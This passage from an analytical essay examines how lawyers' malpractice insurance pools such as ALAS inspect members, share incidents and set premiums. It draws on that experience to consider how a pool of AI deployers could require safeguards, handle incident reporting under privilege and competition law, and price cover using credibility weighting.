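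A pool has to inspect its members to know whether they follow its advice. ALAS's *Betsy Fahey*, a profile of one of its loss prevention lawyers, describes in-depth reviews of a firm's policies, procedures and claims history that lead to recommendations for the firm. MPC, the small pool that San Francisco firms founded, inspects its members every year. According to someone outside MPC, its reviewers can walk the hallways, pick out a lawyer and ask whether they have read the manual, which is harder to prepare for than a questionnaire. Fear of embarrassment also encourages members to comply. One interviewee described meetings where members' claims are shown on a board, and partners who went home determined not to be "the poster child at the next board meeting."

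Controlling claims gives a pool more leverage, because a member facing a claim needs the pool's money. ALAS must approve a firm's choice of defence lawyer and helps manage the claim, whereas commercial insurers largely leave both to big firms. The pool's involvement comes too late to prevent the error behind the claim, but its staff see which of the firm's procedures failed and can raise the matter at the next review.

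Conditions of cover give members a financial reason to follow a rule. Davis (1996), in *Professional Liability Insurers as Regulators of Law Practice*, explains how insurers used exclusions to discourage conduct that the profession allowed. A typical ethics code let a lawyer do business with a client if the terms were fair, the client had a chance to take independent advice, and the client agreed in writing. Some policies excluded claims arising from a lawyer's business interests in a client's affairs even if the lawyer had met all these requirements, so a lawyer who went ahead had no insurance for such claims.

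Excluding a risk is a blunt way to enforce a rule. If the lawyer takes the risk anyway, an injured client may have no insurance to collect. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to prevent the injury. Baker and Swedloff give the example of gun violence. Liability policies exclude most of the claims it could produce, and insurers do very little about it. A pool that excluded AI errors would have just as little reason to help members avoid them.

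An insurer can instead demand better management before it issues or renews a policy. In 1996 Davis found insurers doing this only "in a few instances", though the practice was slowly spreading. Such demands are much more powerful where lawyers can't practise without insurance. Davis argued that a state that requires cover but lets insurers set the terms gives them some of its power to make rules.

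Expulsion is the last resort, and ALAS seldom uses it. It declined to renew 20 firms between 1992 and 2011, in a membership that had peaked at 374 firms in 1991. This low rate could mean that members behave well because they fear expulsion, or that ALAS tolerates a lot before it expels anyone. An expelled firm can usually buy a commercial policy, so the threat should be strongest when commercial insurers are leaving the market.

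### What ALAS requires and others encourage

ALAS requires its members to carry out various risk management activities, whereas commercial insurers at most encourage such activities, according to Baker and Swedloff. An executive at a commercial insurer said that for a big firm paying $1.5 million to $2 million in premium, the insurer sets aside $25,000 to $40,000, or about 2 percent of the premium, for risk management. The insurer asks the firm what worries it, then hires a consultant to give a talk or review the problem.

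Law firms notice the difference. A lawyer whose firm had never belonged to ALAS told Baker and Swedloff that insurers had never asked whether its engagement letters, which set out its terms with clients, should send disputes to arbitration. The lawyer had the impression that ALAS took a view on such things. A lawyer at another firm said that insurers rarely pushed the firm to do anything new, and mainly wanted to know what it was already doing so they could decide how much cover to offer and at what price.

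ALAS's members put up with more interference because they own the pool, but ownership doesn't always make it welcome. One general counsel never recommended joining ALAS because of the time and energy membership would take. Baker and Swedloff also cite John Rappaport's research on insurance for American police forces, which found that some cities preferred commercial insurers to municipal pools because the insurers tended to be less aggressive about loss prevention.

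It is hard to show that compulsion gets better results. A senior executive at a commercial insurer told Baker and Swedloff that ALAS was famous for its loss prevention, but that its loss history was no better or worse than the commercial market's. The executive thought that any firm above a certain size already had conflict checks, deadline calendars and some review by colleagues, which left an insurer little to add. This is a competitor's opinion, given without figures. Still, Baker and Swedloff's 2015 article reports a prevailing belief in the market that ALAS's claims experience is broadly similar to that of other firms that could join.

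If that belief is right, it counts somewhat against ALAS, whose selective admissions alone should have kept its losses below average. Commercial insurers copied many of ALAS's methods, however, so the methods may still have worked without giving ALAS an advantage. But a deployers' pool shouldn't assume that making a practice compulsory will achieve much more than offering it to members who already want it.

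### Why small firms get so little

Nearly three-quarters of American lawyers in private practice work in firms with fewer than twenty lawyers. Their insurance is very different from ALAS's. An underwriter described it to Baker and Swedloff as "cookie cutter", with the same wording and basic rates for every firm. Insurers consider a small firm's areas of practice but barely examine the firm itself. An executive said of firms below 35 lawyers, "You just don't have the time and you can't afford it."

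Oregon's compulsory fund charges each lawyer $3,500. Two percent of that is $70, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a consultant's time, let alone a visit. Seven thousand lawyers would provide $490,000, enough for a telephone advice line and some courses but not for 7,000 inspections. Written advice costs about the same however many lawyers read it, but the cost of inspection rises with every member. A visit to a large firm may also prevent a claim for tens of millions of dollars, whereas a lawyer working alone rarely has a policy that would pay anything like that.

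Insurers can't easily raise prices to pay for more prevention. One chief executive said that many lawyers wouldn't pay even an extra $250 for $200,000 of cover per claim, and that such customers left the company to go uninsured, not to join a competitor. A pool that asks too much of small members may lose them, and its influence over them, unless the law forces them to stay.

Many small firms buy from insurers with links to state bar associations, a network of mutual companies and similar groups. Yet Baker and Swedloff say that insurers in the small-firm market generally do little to tailor advice or to adjust premiums for particular safety practices. A firm's size seems to matter more than who owns its insurer.

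*Legal Malpractice Insurance and Loss Prevention* (Cohen, 1997) argued that malpractice insurers were increasingly regulating lawyers' behaviour and might be starting to replace the firm and the bar in that role. *Regulators at the Margins* (Levin, 2016) drew on surveys, insurers' documents, and interviews with insurers and insured lawyers. It found that malpractice insurers appeared to regulate the behaviour of solo and small-firm lawyers only in limited ways.

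Levin found that title insurers, which protect property buyers against defects in ownership, regulated some property lawyers much more effectively than malpractice insurers did. One likely reason is that a title insurer deals with a property lawyer on each sale, while a malpractice insurer may hear from the same lawyer only at renewal. A pool of AI deployers could have similarly frequent contact with its members if their systems sent it records automatically.

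Levin proposed that malpractice insurers review small firms' engagement letters and require risk management courses in return for lower premiums. Small-firm lawyers could find this unwelcome. MyShingle, a blog for them, responded in *As If Solos & Smalls Weren't Regulated Enough* (2016) by calling their supposed misconduct a problem "that doesn't need fixing". It argued that many disciplinary complaints must be frivolous because so few lead to malpractice suits. That doesn't follow, since a client who has lost $2,000 may well complain to the bar but never sue because the lawsuit would cost more than it could recover.

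Insurers can make prevention cheaper by sharing its cost. In 2019 the Chicago law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson announced a partnership with 14 malpractice insurers to give solo and small-firm lawyers risk management advice, according to Business Insurance's *Law firm offers risk management platform to small practices* (2019). Such partnerships can get good advice to lawyers whose own insurer couldn't afford to write it, but they don't fund visits to the lawyers' offices.

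### Law firms as AI deployers

Law firms already use AI, so their insurers have started to face the problems that a deployers' pool would have. In September 2025 a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an appeal that contained 21 fake quotations from ChatGPT, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. A survey by the broker EPIC found that AI-related claims against lawyers had begun to reach insurers by mid-2026 (Insurance Business, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, 2026).

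ALAS's head of loss prevention, Nesheba Kittling, recommends private, closed AI tools because client information that lawyers enter into an open system could leak, according to ALAS's *Nesheba Kittling Quoted in Law.com Article*. ALAS presents this as advice, not as a condition of cover. At its annual meeting in June, ALAS (2026) listed the rise of generative AI among the subjects that its loss prevention services address.

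ALAS may be able to influence how members use AI without a formal condition. Its reviewers already examine a member's policies and procedures, so they can ask which AI tools the member's lawyers use and who checks the output. They can ask firms that apply to join the same questions.

An insurer has more reason to press members to avoid a risk if its policy covers the resulting losses. An article on the Utah State Bar's website, under the logo of the lawyers' insurer ALPS, warns that a malpractice policy quite possibly wouldn't cover a leak of client information through an AI tool, because most such policies exclude intentional acts and breaches of confidentiality that don't result from negligence. ALAS's policy expressly covers claims over a breach of client data. ALAS therefore stands to pay when a member uses an open tool carelessly, which gives it a direct financial reason to steer members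 away from such tools. An insurer that excludes these leaks leaves the risk to the lawyer or the firm's cyber insurer.

Courts can spare a pool from having to persuade its members that checking AI output is necessary. In June 2026 Rhode Island's Supreme Court issued advisory guidance under which lawyers must verify AI-generated citations and legal assertions before filing them, Insurance Business reported. A pool whose members practise there only has to find out whether they do it. Citations are unusually easy to check, because the pool can look up whether a case exists. It takes far longer to discover that an AI summary of a 200-page contract has left out an important clause.

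### What a pool could require of other deployers

A pool could set four requirements that would suit many kinds of deployer. Members would have to limit what an AI agent may do without permission, keep logs, have a person review certain outputs, and test a new version of a system before switching to it. Each requirement leaves evidence that an inspector could examine, but each is also easy to evade.

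| Requirement | What an inspector could check | How a member could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | Whether it can exceed its permissions in a test account | Let the agent work through an employee's unrestricted account |
| Logs | Complete records for cases that the inspector picks | Record the output but not the instructions and data behind it |
| Human review | Time spent, corrections made, and deliberate errors caught | Approve everything unread |
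| Tests before an update | Results for the old and new versions on the same cases | Test only easy cases |

Limits and logs would work well as conditions of cover. An agent either can or can't delete a hospital's patient records, and both the hospital and the pool can check this before anything goes wrong. Human review is a poor fit for a strict condition because its value depends on how well the reviewer does it. If the pool could refuse a claim whenever a doctor had read a discharge letter too quickly, every serious claim might lead to a dispute over whether the doctor had spent enough time on the letter.

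Refusing to pay would also hurt the patient. Someone who got the wrong dose needs the money just as much when the hospital broke the pool's rules. A pool could pay the patient first and then recover part of the money from the hospital. ALAS says it hasn't had a coverage dispute proceeding with a member firm in over 25 years, which suggests that a demanding pool doesn't have to fight its members over payment.

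Testing could partly solve the small members' problem. A pool could write 500 difficult discharge letters once and run them through every member's system, which would cost far less than visiting each clinic. But a common test can miss faults that come from a member's own settings, such as when an employer sets screening software to reject certain applicants. The pool would still need to check some small members individually, perhaps a random few each year.

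Someone has to inspect members' safeguards, and self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and the two surveys asked different people, so part of the gap may not be real. Still, the gap suggests that some underwriters have been taking their customers' safeguards on trust.

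The pool's own staff could inspect members, as ALAS's do. They would need to understand both AI systems and the work those systems are used for, because an engineer may miss that a discharge letter is medically absurd, and a doctor may miss that an agent has access to every record in the building. Such people are expensive, which again favours large members.

Outside auditors could spread the cost of assessing members. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider which standards an auditor has checked a policyholder against, and use the audit report to speed up their own assessment. They also suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

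AI agents do not yet have an equally settled system. In 2026 Trout and colleagues listed prescriptive standards for agents, and accreditation for the auditors who would apply them, among the things the industry still needed to develop. A pool that required a clean audit for cover today would have to decide for itself which standard and auditors to trust. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in such standards, but the 36 other contributors include people from rival insurers, universities and AI developers.

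Electrical testing is also an imperfect model. A laboratory can test one lamp and expect the next thousand to behave the same way, but an AI system can behave differently in two hospitals that have connected it to different records, or after an update. An annual certificate could be out of date within weeks, so a pool would need to say which changes require a new test. Replacing the underlying model surely should require one, but a small change to the wording of the instructions may matter just as much, and some members make such changes every day.

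Foundation model providers could monitor members more continuously. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with them to check policyholders' controls. A provider can see how often a member's agent calls its model, and perhaps whether certain safeguards are on, but not whether a doctor read the letter before signing it. The provider's model may also have caused the injury, so a pool shouldn't rely on the provider's evidence alone.

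### Fewer lawsuits or less harm?

Each of the paper-only responses in the table might still help a member in court. A hospital can show the judge a review policy and a doctor's signature on every letter, even if the doctor read none of them. Critics of insurers' safety advice worry that advice aimed at reducing claims may make organisations harder to sue without making anyone safer.

In *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), Talesh studied the problem in employment practices insurance, which pays when employees or job applicants sue an employer for discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Five insurers sold it in 1991 and more than fifty-five by 2012. ALAS sells similar cover to 138 of its member firms. Talesh attended four industry conferences, interviewed 29 people there, and examined webinars, policies and loss prevention manuals to see what insurers and their advisers told employers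 about the law.

The industry mostly described discrimination law as a financial risk. It stressed the threat of lawsuits, then offered training, manuals and model procedures to reduce it. Talesh concluded that these services might sometimes make workplaces fairer and at other times might only help employers defend against claims. Earlier research on employers, which Talesh reviews, suggests how the second outcome could happen. Managers recast sexual harassment complaints as personality conflicts, and internal procedures discouraged complaints instead of resolving them.

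Talesh's study can't show how often this happens. It has no data on how the insurance affected employers' behaviour, or on whether their employees faced more or less discrimination. The interviews lasted five to thirty minutes, and people at an insurance conference would probably talk about lawsuits even if their advice also protected workers. The study does show that an industry can build a large prevention business without anyone having to show that it prevents the harm.

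Lawyers' pools have mixed aims too. An arbitration clause in an engagement letter may make a dispute cheaper and keep it out of the newspapers, but it doesn't prevent the lawyer's mistake. ALAS reports that it has won all 20 of the malpractice claims it took through trial or arbitration since the start of 2022. This record is excellent for its members, but it doesn't show whether their clients suffered fewer errors.

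The best reply is that an insurer's motives matter less than the effects of what it does. Baker and Swedloff accept that insurers want to reduce payouts and don't seek to improve lawyers' service for its own sake. Davis similarly argues that insurers excluded conflicts of interest from coverage to protect profits, but had lost money on these cases partly because lawyers with divided loyalties had harmed clients. When injured people usually notice the injury and can prove it, preventing injuries is a good way to prevent claims. Anaesthetists' monitors helped prevent both injuries and claims.

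The reply is weaker when victims can't tell what has happened. If a lender's model is biased against one ethnic group, few rejected applicants will ever know, so few will sue. The lender could compare its decisions across groups, but the results might become evidence against it. A pool that cared only about claims might advise its members against doing this, and that advice could save money for years while more people were denied loans they should have got.

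A pool can guard against this by measuring errors as well as counting claims. For human review, it could slip ten discharge letters with known mistakes into a doctor's queue, make sure that none reached a patient, and count how many the doctor caught. If the doctor caught only two, the hospital's review policy would be doing little for patients, even though it looked good in court. For lending, the pool could require the lender to make the comparison across groups and fix any problems it found.

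Members might not vote for such rules, however. The ten letters would probably save a hospital pool money, because patients who get the wrong dose often find out, but the lending test could cost members money and uncover claims that nobody would otherwise have brought. Outside directors could argue for the test, but on a board like the Oregon fund's, where two of the nine directors are from outside the bar, the members' representatives could easily outvote them. A regulator could require the test for every lender that uses AI, insured or not, and let the pool carry it out.

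## How competitors share incidents, and what stops them

A lender that tests its model for bias, or a hospital that counts the errors its doctors miss, creates a record that could help someone sue it. A pool needs members to keep such records and share them, sometimes with direct competitors. Large law firms already do something close to this. Baker and Swedloff (2017), in *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms*, treat it as a puzzle that firms competing for the same clients show one another their finances, growth plans, risk controls and possible malpractice claims, and pay to take part.

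### Why rival law firms confide in one another

Interviewees most stressed the stability of lawyers' pools, which, unlike commercial insurers, have no other business to move to. Members often pay extra for this stability, and one broker thought any law firm could probably save 10 percent with a single phone call. One interviewee said that Hank Greenberg, then head of the insurer AIG, had wanted to raise premiums substantially for BAR, the New York firms' pool. BAR had a three-year policy, so it kept AIG's cover at the old price and replaced the company soon afterwards.

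Sharing information also lets members judge whom they are insuring. A partner in a small pool doubted that an insurance executive in Europe could tell a good New York firm from a bad one, whereas the pool's members had known each other for decades. A commercial insurance executive said that MPC, the San Francisco pool, would credit its excellent results to peer review and to questions "that no firm was gonna answer an insurance underwriter about."

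Members also trust their pool to pay. Several contrasted this with commercial insurers, and two lawyers mentioned a "horror story" in which the Philadelphia firm Pepper Hamilton and its insurers went to court over cover for a claim. A firm that expects its insurer to look for reasons not to pay has good reason to say as little as possible about early signs of trouble.

Baker and Swedloff add professional independence to these explanations, as the reason lawyers accept instructions from their peers that they would resent from an insurance company.

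The evidence for this is what lawyers said about themselves in interviews. According to the article in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*, the interviews typically lasted 30 minutes to an hour, and the researchers coded the transcripts by theme. Sixteen of the 53 interviewees were law firms' general counsels or their associates, and nine were brokers. The researchers also sent drafts to some interviewees so they could correct mistakes. Still, general counsels who spend days each year on a pool have a reason to defend doing so.

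The independence explanation is also rather broad. Stable insurance counts as promoting independence because it spares partners the distraction of looking for new cover, but by that standard, anything that spares them a distraction would count. Stability and better knowledge of fellow members are simpler explanations and seem stronger, partly because some brokers and commercial insurers gave similar accounts.

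AI deployers would probably value stability just as much, but they would have to build the trust from scratch.

### An incident's route through a pool

Suppose a partner at an ALAS firm discovers that a colleague has missed a filing deadline. The firm tells ALAS's claims lawyers, many of whom come from member firms, and they help manage the defence. If the claim is large, the reinsurers normally hear about it too. ALAS's loss prevention lawyers can then turn the mistake into general advice for every member firm.

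In the small pools, the rival firms themselves see much more. These pools rely on staff from a large insurance broker and on committees of partners from the member firms. A member of one pool described handling a claim as calling a colleague at another firm "that you've been working with for the last 25 years." But the small pools share almost nothing outside the group. They publish no annual reports, and neither they nor their members usually speak publicly about how they operate.

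The embarrassment of seeing their claims on a board at these meetings may push firms to improve, but it may also discourage them from reporting near misses. A firm has to report a claim to be paid by the pool, but it gains nothing directly by reporting an error that a secretary caught in time. A pool could therefore let a small committee see which firm made each claim, and remove firms' names from near-miss reports.

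Different readers need different versions of an AI error report. If a hospital's system puts the wrong dose in a discharge letter, the claims staff need the patient's file, the doctor's account and the system's log. The people who study causes need the log and the software version but not the patient's name. Other hospitals mostly need a quick way to check for the fault and a warning, perhaps that the program copies prescriptions overnight and can print yesterday's dose.

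The warning has to name the product, or members won't know whether they use it. The vendor may object, and its contract may forbid customers from publishing test results. Removing the hospital's name is easier, but in a group as small as MPC, which has nine member firms, people can often guess whose incident it was.

### Protecting the report or the person who makes it

One way American law encourages people to report mistakes is by protecting the documents they write about them. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a federally listed patient safety organisation. With narrow exceptions, claimants can't obtain that analysis or use it in court, though they can still get the patient's medical record and documents the hospital keeps for other reasons. CRICO, the Harvard hospitals' pool, has its own patient safety organisation,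 so the same institution can both insure hospitals and receive their protected reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, mainly protects individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, can't use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an accidental violation that the FAA discovers some other way, if the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

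| | Patient safety organisation | NASA's reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reporter | Hospital or other care provider | Individual pilot, controller or mechanic |
| In a lawsuit | Claimants generally can't get the analysis | No general privilege, but NASA keeps no name to hand over |
| Punishment for the error | No immunity | Many accidental violations go unpunished |
| What the public sees | Mostly combined findings | Individual reports without names |

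The aviation system can offer leniency to people who report incidents because the FAA agreed to waive some penalties. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary database for AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST could keep the names of banks and hospitals secret, but because it doesn't license them, it could offer leniency only if their regulators joined the scheme.

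A hospital may already be able to report an AI error to a patient safety organisation, but a bank or an employer has no equivalent and has to rely on the ordinary rules about lawyers and evidence.

### When lawyers advise against writing it down

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Legal privilege protects confidential advice from a lawyer and, less completely, material that a party prepares for litigation. A report written to prevent the next accident may have neither protection.

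In the English case *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered the Board to give a widow its internal report on the locomotive collision that killed her husband, a railwayman. The Board's officials had written the report both to prevent further accidents and to prepare for a possible lawsuit. The Lords ordered its disclosure because preparing for the lawsuit had not been the dominant purpose. Under this test, an inquiry has less protection from disclosure the more it is about safety.

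Putting a lawyer in charge of an investigation doesn't always protect the report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, the US bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court made the bank give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a very similar one for business reasons anyway.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines how lawyers respond to this risk, using more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. It found that lawyers who managed the response to a breach often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or to write no report at all. The lawyers also withheld written findings from insurers, so an insurer could pay for a breach without learning which defence had failed.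 Interviews can't show how many later breaches this caused, but a company that received no written recommendations would plausibly fix less.

Cyber insurers helped create the problem, since many of them choose the law firms that take charge after a breach. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that critics have found insurers more generally encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information. An AI pool that copied the cyber insurers' approach could save money on each claim but lose the records it needs to prevent later claims.

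A pool could instead separate the facts from the legal analysis. It could require every member to routinely preserve logs, software versions and a timeline, and accept that claimants may obtain them. Lawyers could then direct a confidential review of who might be liable. A log showing that a doctor approved forty letters in ten minutes would hurt the hospital in court, but records of careful testing would help it.

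Sharing the confidential review with the pool's members is riskier, because disclosure to outsiders usually ends lawyer–client privilege in the United States. There are exceptions for parties with a common legal interest. The staff who defend the claim may well qualify, but the other members probably don't.

Members also don't want competitors to see their commercial secrets, such as the instructions and cut-off scores a lender uses to make loan decisions. The pool's staff could keep the full file to themselves and tell members only what went wrong and how to fix it. That would also limit damage to the lender's reputation, and competition law is another reason to do it.

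### Competition law and pooled data

Insurers have long shared data on past losses because few have enough claims to set prices alone. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. Pooling historical loss data to price cover usually falls within the exemption.

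The exemption doesn't cover everything an insurer does with its members. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that this was not the business of insurance, partly because the committee's work involved people outside the insurance industry and didn't spread risk. The ruling left such peer review subject to ordinary antitrust law but didn't make it illegal.

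A deployers' pool could run into the same limit. Counting members' losses to set their charges is probably exempt from antitrust law, but a meeting where banks compare how their models set interest rates almost certainly isn't, and could look like price-fixing. A joint decision to stop buying from a vendor with a poor safety record might amount to a boycott, so the pool would do better to share its test results with members and let each one decide whether to buy.

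The European Union once exempted insurers' joint studies of past losses, and some of their risk-sharing pools, from its general ban on anticompetitive agreements, but it let the exemption expire on 31 March 2017. Insurers now have to judge for themselves whether their cooperation complies with the ban. The United Kingdom has a similar ban under its Competition Act 1998. In both places, old and combined figures are safer to exchange than current figures from a named company, and future prices are the riskiest. A warning about a faulty product involves no prices, so it should be among the easiest disclosures for a pool to defend.

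Cyber insurers have shown that competitors can set up a shared data company under these rules. AIG, Chubb, Travelers and four others founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to pool their data, with "strict antitrust review and guidance", according to Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021). It later worked with PERILS, a Swiss company, on an index of industry-wide cyber losses. In 2026 Trout and colleagues still cited it as the model for a shared AI incident database. But its founders were insurers, not the companies that were attacked, and pooling insurers' data can't recover findings that lawyers kept out of the insurers' files.

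### What AI deployers have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this duty has had no practical effect yet. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities.

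The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty seems to start on the same dates.

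Even then, the reporting duty will leave out many incidents. A biased hiring or lending model would be covered, but an airline's chatbot generally wouldn't, and a program that drafts discharge letters might be covered only if it counted as a medical device. Near misses don't have to be reported. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendments give the office exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or corporate group.

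Public databases don't replace incident sharing between competitors, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both depend heavily on news reports. Jake Moffatt's C$812 dispute with Air Canada became famous because of the airline's strange argument, but a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects never reaches a newspaper. News stories also rarely include the system's logs or the number of times it worked properly, so readers usually can't calculate an error rate from them.

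American plans have concentrated on cyberattacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. By February 2026 the plan for the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" without a launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

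In July, the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities they find, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By November, public discussion of a White House AI task force had left out CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that had been working on the AI-ISAC. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

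The legal protection for this sharing is weak. The administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). That law shields companies from liability for certain kinds of sharing, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to let operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences but adopted no new protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The government's new council for infrastructure companies also lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

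The 2015 law covers information about cyber threats and defences. Renewing it would help a pool whose members suffer attacks through their AI agents, but would do little for one whose members worry about biased lending decisions or wrong medication doses.

### Who else needs to know?

Secrecy helps members to be frank, but it can leave other people in danger. Suppose a pool of 50 hospitals finds that a popular program prints old prescriptions, and that 500 hospitals use it. If the pool warns only its members, patients at the other 450 are still at risk. Members might not want to give away a discovery they paid for, but that is a poor reason to let patients take the wrong dose. The pool can publish the warning without revealing which hospital made the mistake, much as Harvard's anaesthetists published their monitoring standards but not the claims behind them.

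Injured people have a stronger claim to the details. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients the right to see hospitals' records of adverse medical incidents. A hospital later argued that the federal patient safety law let it withhold some of them, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2017. The hospital had reason to fear that staff might write less if patients could read the records. But a patient who can't find out what happened can't hold anyone responsible, so a pool should at least require members to tell injured people the facts, even if it keeps the discussion of causes private.

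Trout and colleagues want both voluntary, anonymous reporting and a legal requirement to disclose severe AI incidents. Members might tell their pool less if they knew the worst cases would become public. Aviation suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. American operators must report accidents to federal investigators, and pilots still send NASA large numbers of confidential reports about less serious events.

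Bias tests are the hardest case. A lender may avoid them if claimants can obtain the results, but if claimants can't, the lender may fix its model and never compensate the people it wrongly turned down. A legislature could protect the results if the lender reports any serious disparity to its regulator and reconsiders the affected applications. The lender would still have to pay for its mistake, but it would have less reason to avoid testing.

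## Whether premiums reward safer members

A pool that holds its members' claims, incident reports and test results could use them to set premiums. Charging safer members less seems fair and gives everyone a reason to take care, but it is hard to work out which members are safer.

Under a flat charge, all members pay the same rate, such as a fixed amount per lawyer. Experience rating adjusts the charge for a member's past claims. A practice discount lowers it for members who do something the pool thinks prevents losses, such as taking a course. Suppose two hospitals use AI to draft the same number of discharge letters. One tests every update but has had a claim, while the other tests nothing and has had none. Under a flat charge, they pay the same. The hospital that tests pays more than the other under experience rating, and less if the pool gives a discount for testing.

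### ALAS's single price

Commercial insurers price each large law firm individually. They consider its number of lawyers, location, areas of practice and past claims, according to the brokers and executives whom Baker and Swedloff interviewed. One broker called patent applications a dangerous area because a missed filing date can cost the client a great deal. ALAS charges a uniform price per lawyer regardless of a firm's location, areas of practice or past claims, so a firm with five recent claims pays the same rate for the same cover as a firm with none.

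To stop careless firms from costing the rest too much, ALAS relies instead on admissions checks, compulsory risk management, control of claims and occasional refusals to renew. The retention also has some of the same effect as experience rating. If a firm with a $1 million retention has six claims of $300,000 each, it pays the whole $1.8 million itself.

A single price gives the firms with the best records a reason to leave. Senior brokers told Baker and Swedloff that many ALAS members could save as much as 30 percent in the commercial market. Brokers have an interest in saying so, and an insurer that looked closely at a firm might not offer the price the broker expected. Still, members that buy extra cover above ALAS's limits already deal with commercial insurers, so they hear such offers at every renewal. Ireland's solicitors' fund went further than ALAS by charging big and small firms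 the same fixed sum, as Dorgan recalls in *Rescue of SMDF* (2022).

### How much a member's record reveals

ALAS's single price is easier to defend when we see how little one firm's claims reveal. Actuaries use a credibility factor, Z, to decide how much weight a member's own record deserves. The member's charge is then Z times the charge its own record suggests, plus (1 − Z) times the pool's average charge. One standard rule is:

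Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082), capped at 1

A member expected to have four claims gets a Z, the weight given to its own claims record, of about 6 percent. Its charge should rise by only 6 percent if it has eight claims and fall by 6 percent if it has none. A pool with 400 claims gets a Z of about 61 percent, so even the pool should give 39 percent weight to outside data, such as other insurers' claims, when it sets its average price.

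The figure of 1,082 depends on how much random variation the insurer will accept. If claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, or about 33 for 1,082 expected claims. A count this large falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its average about 90 percent of the time, and 1.645 times 33 is 54, or 5 percent of 1,082. The rule therefore gives a record full weight when the number of claims has a 90 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the expected number. An insurer that accepted a 10 percent error would need only 271 claims for full weight, and would give four claims a weight of 12 percent.

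The rule also does not account for the size of claims, which varies widely in law and medicine. If the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, the insurer needs five times as many claims, about 5,400. The weight on four claims then falls below 3 percent.

If all 224 ALAS firms were equally careful and each could expect four claims over some period, chance alone would give about eleven firms eight or more claims and about four firms none. Strong experience rating would then raise premiums for the eleven and lower them for the four because of luck.

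But the 1,082 rule ignores how much members really differ, which is a serious weakness. Another method, Bühlmann credibility, accounts for these differences. If the standard deviation of members' true claim rates is half the average rate, the method gives a record with four expected claims a weight of 50 percent. If the standard deviation is only a fifth of the average, the weight is about 14 percent. This gives ALAS a better argument for its single price, because its members have all passed the same checks and so probably differ less than firms in the open market. A pool that has to accept everyone, such as Oregon's, has more reason to look at individual records.

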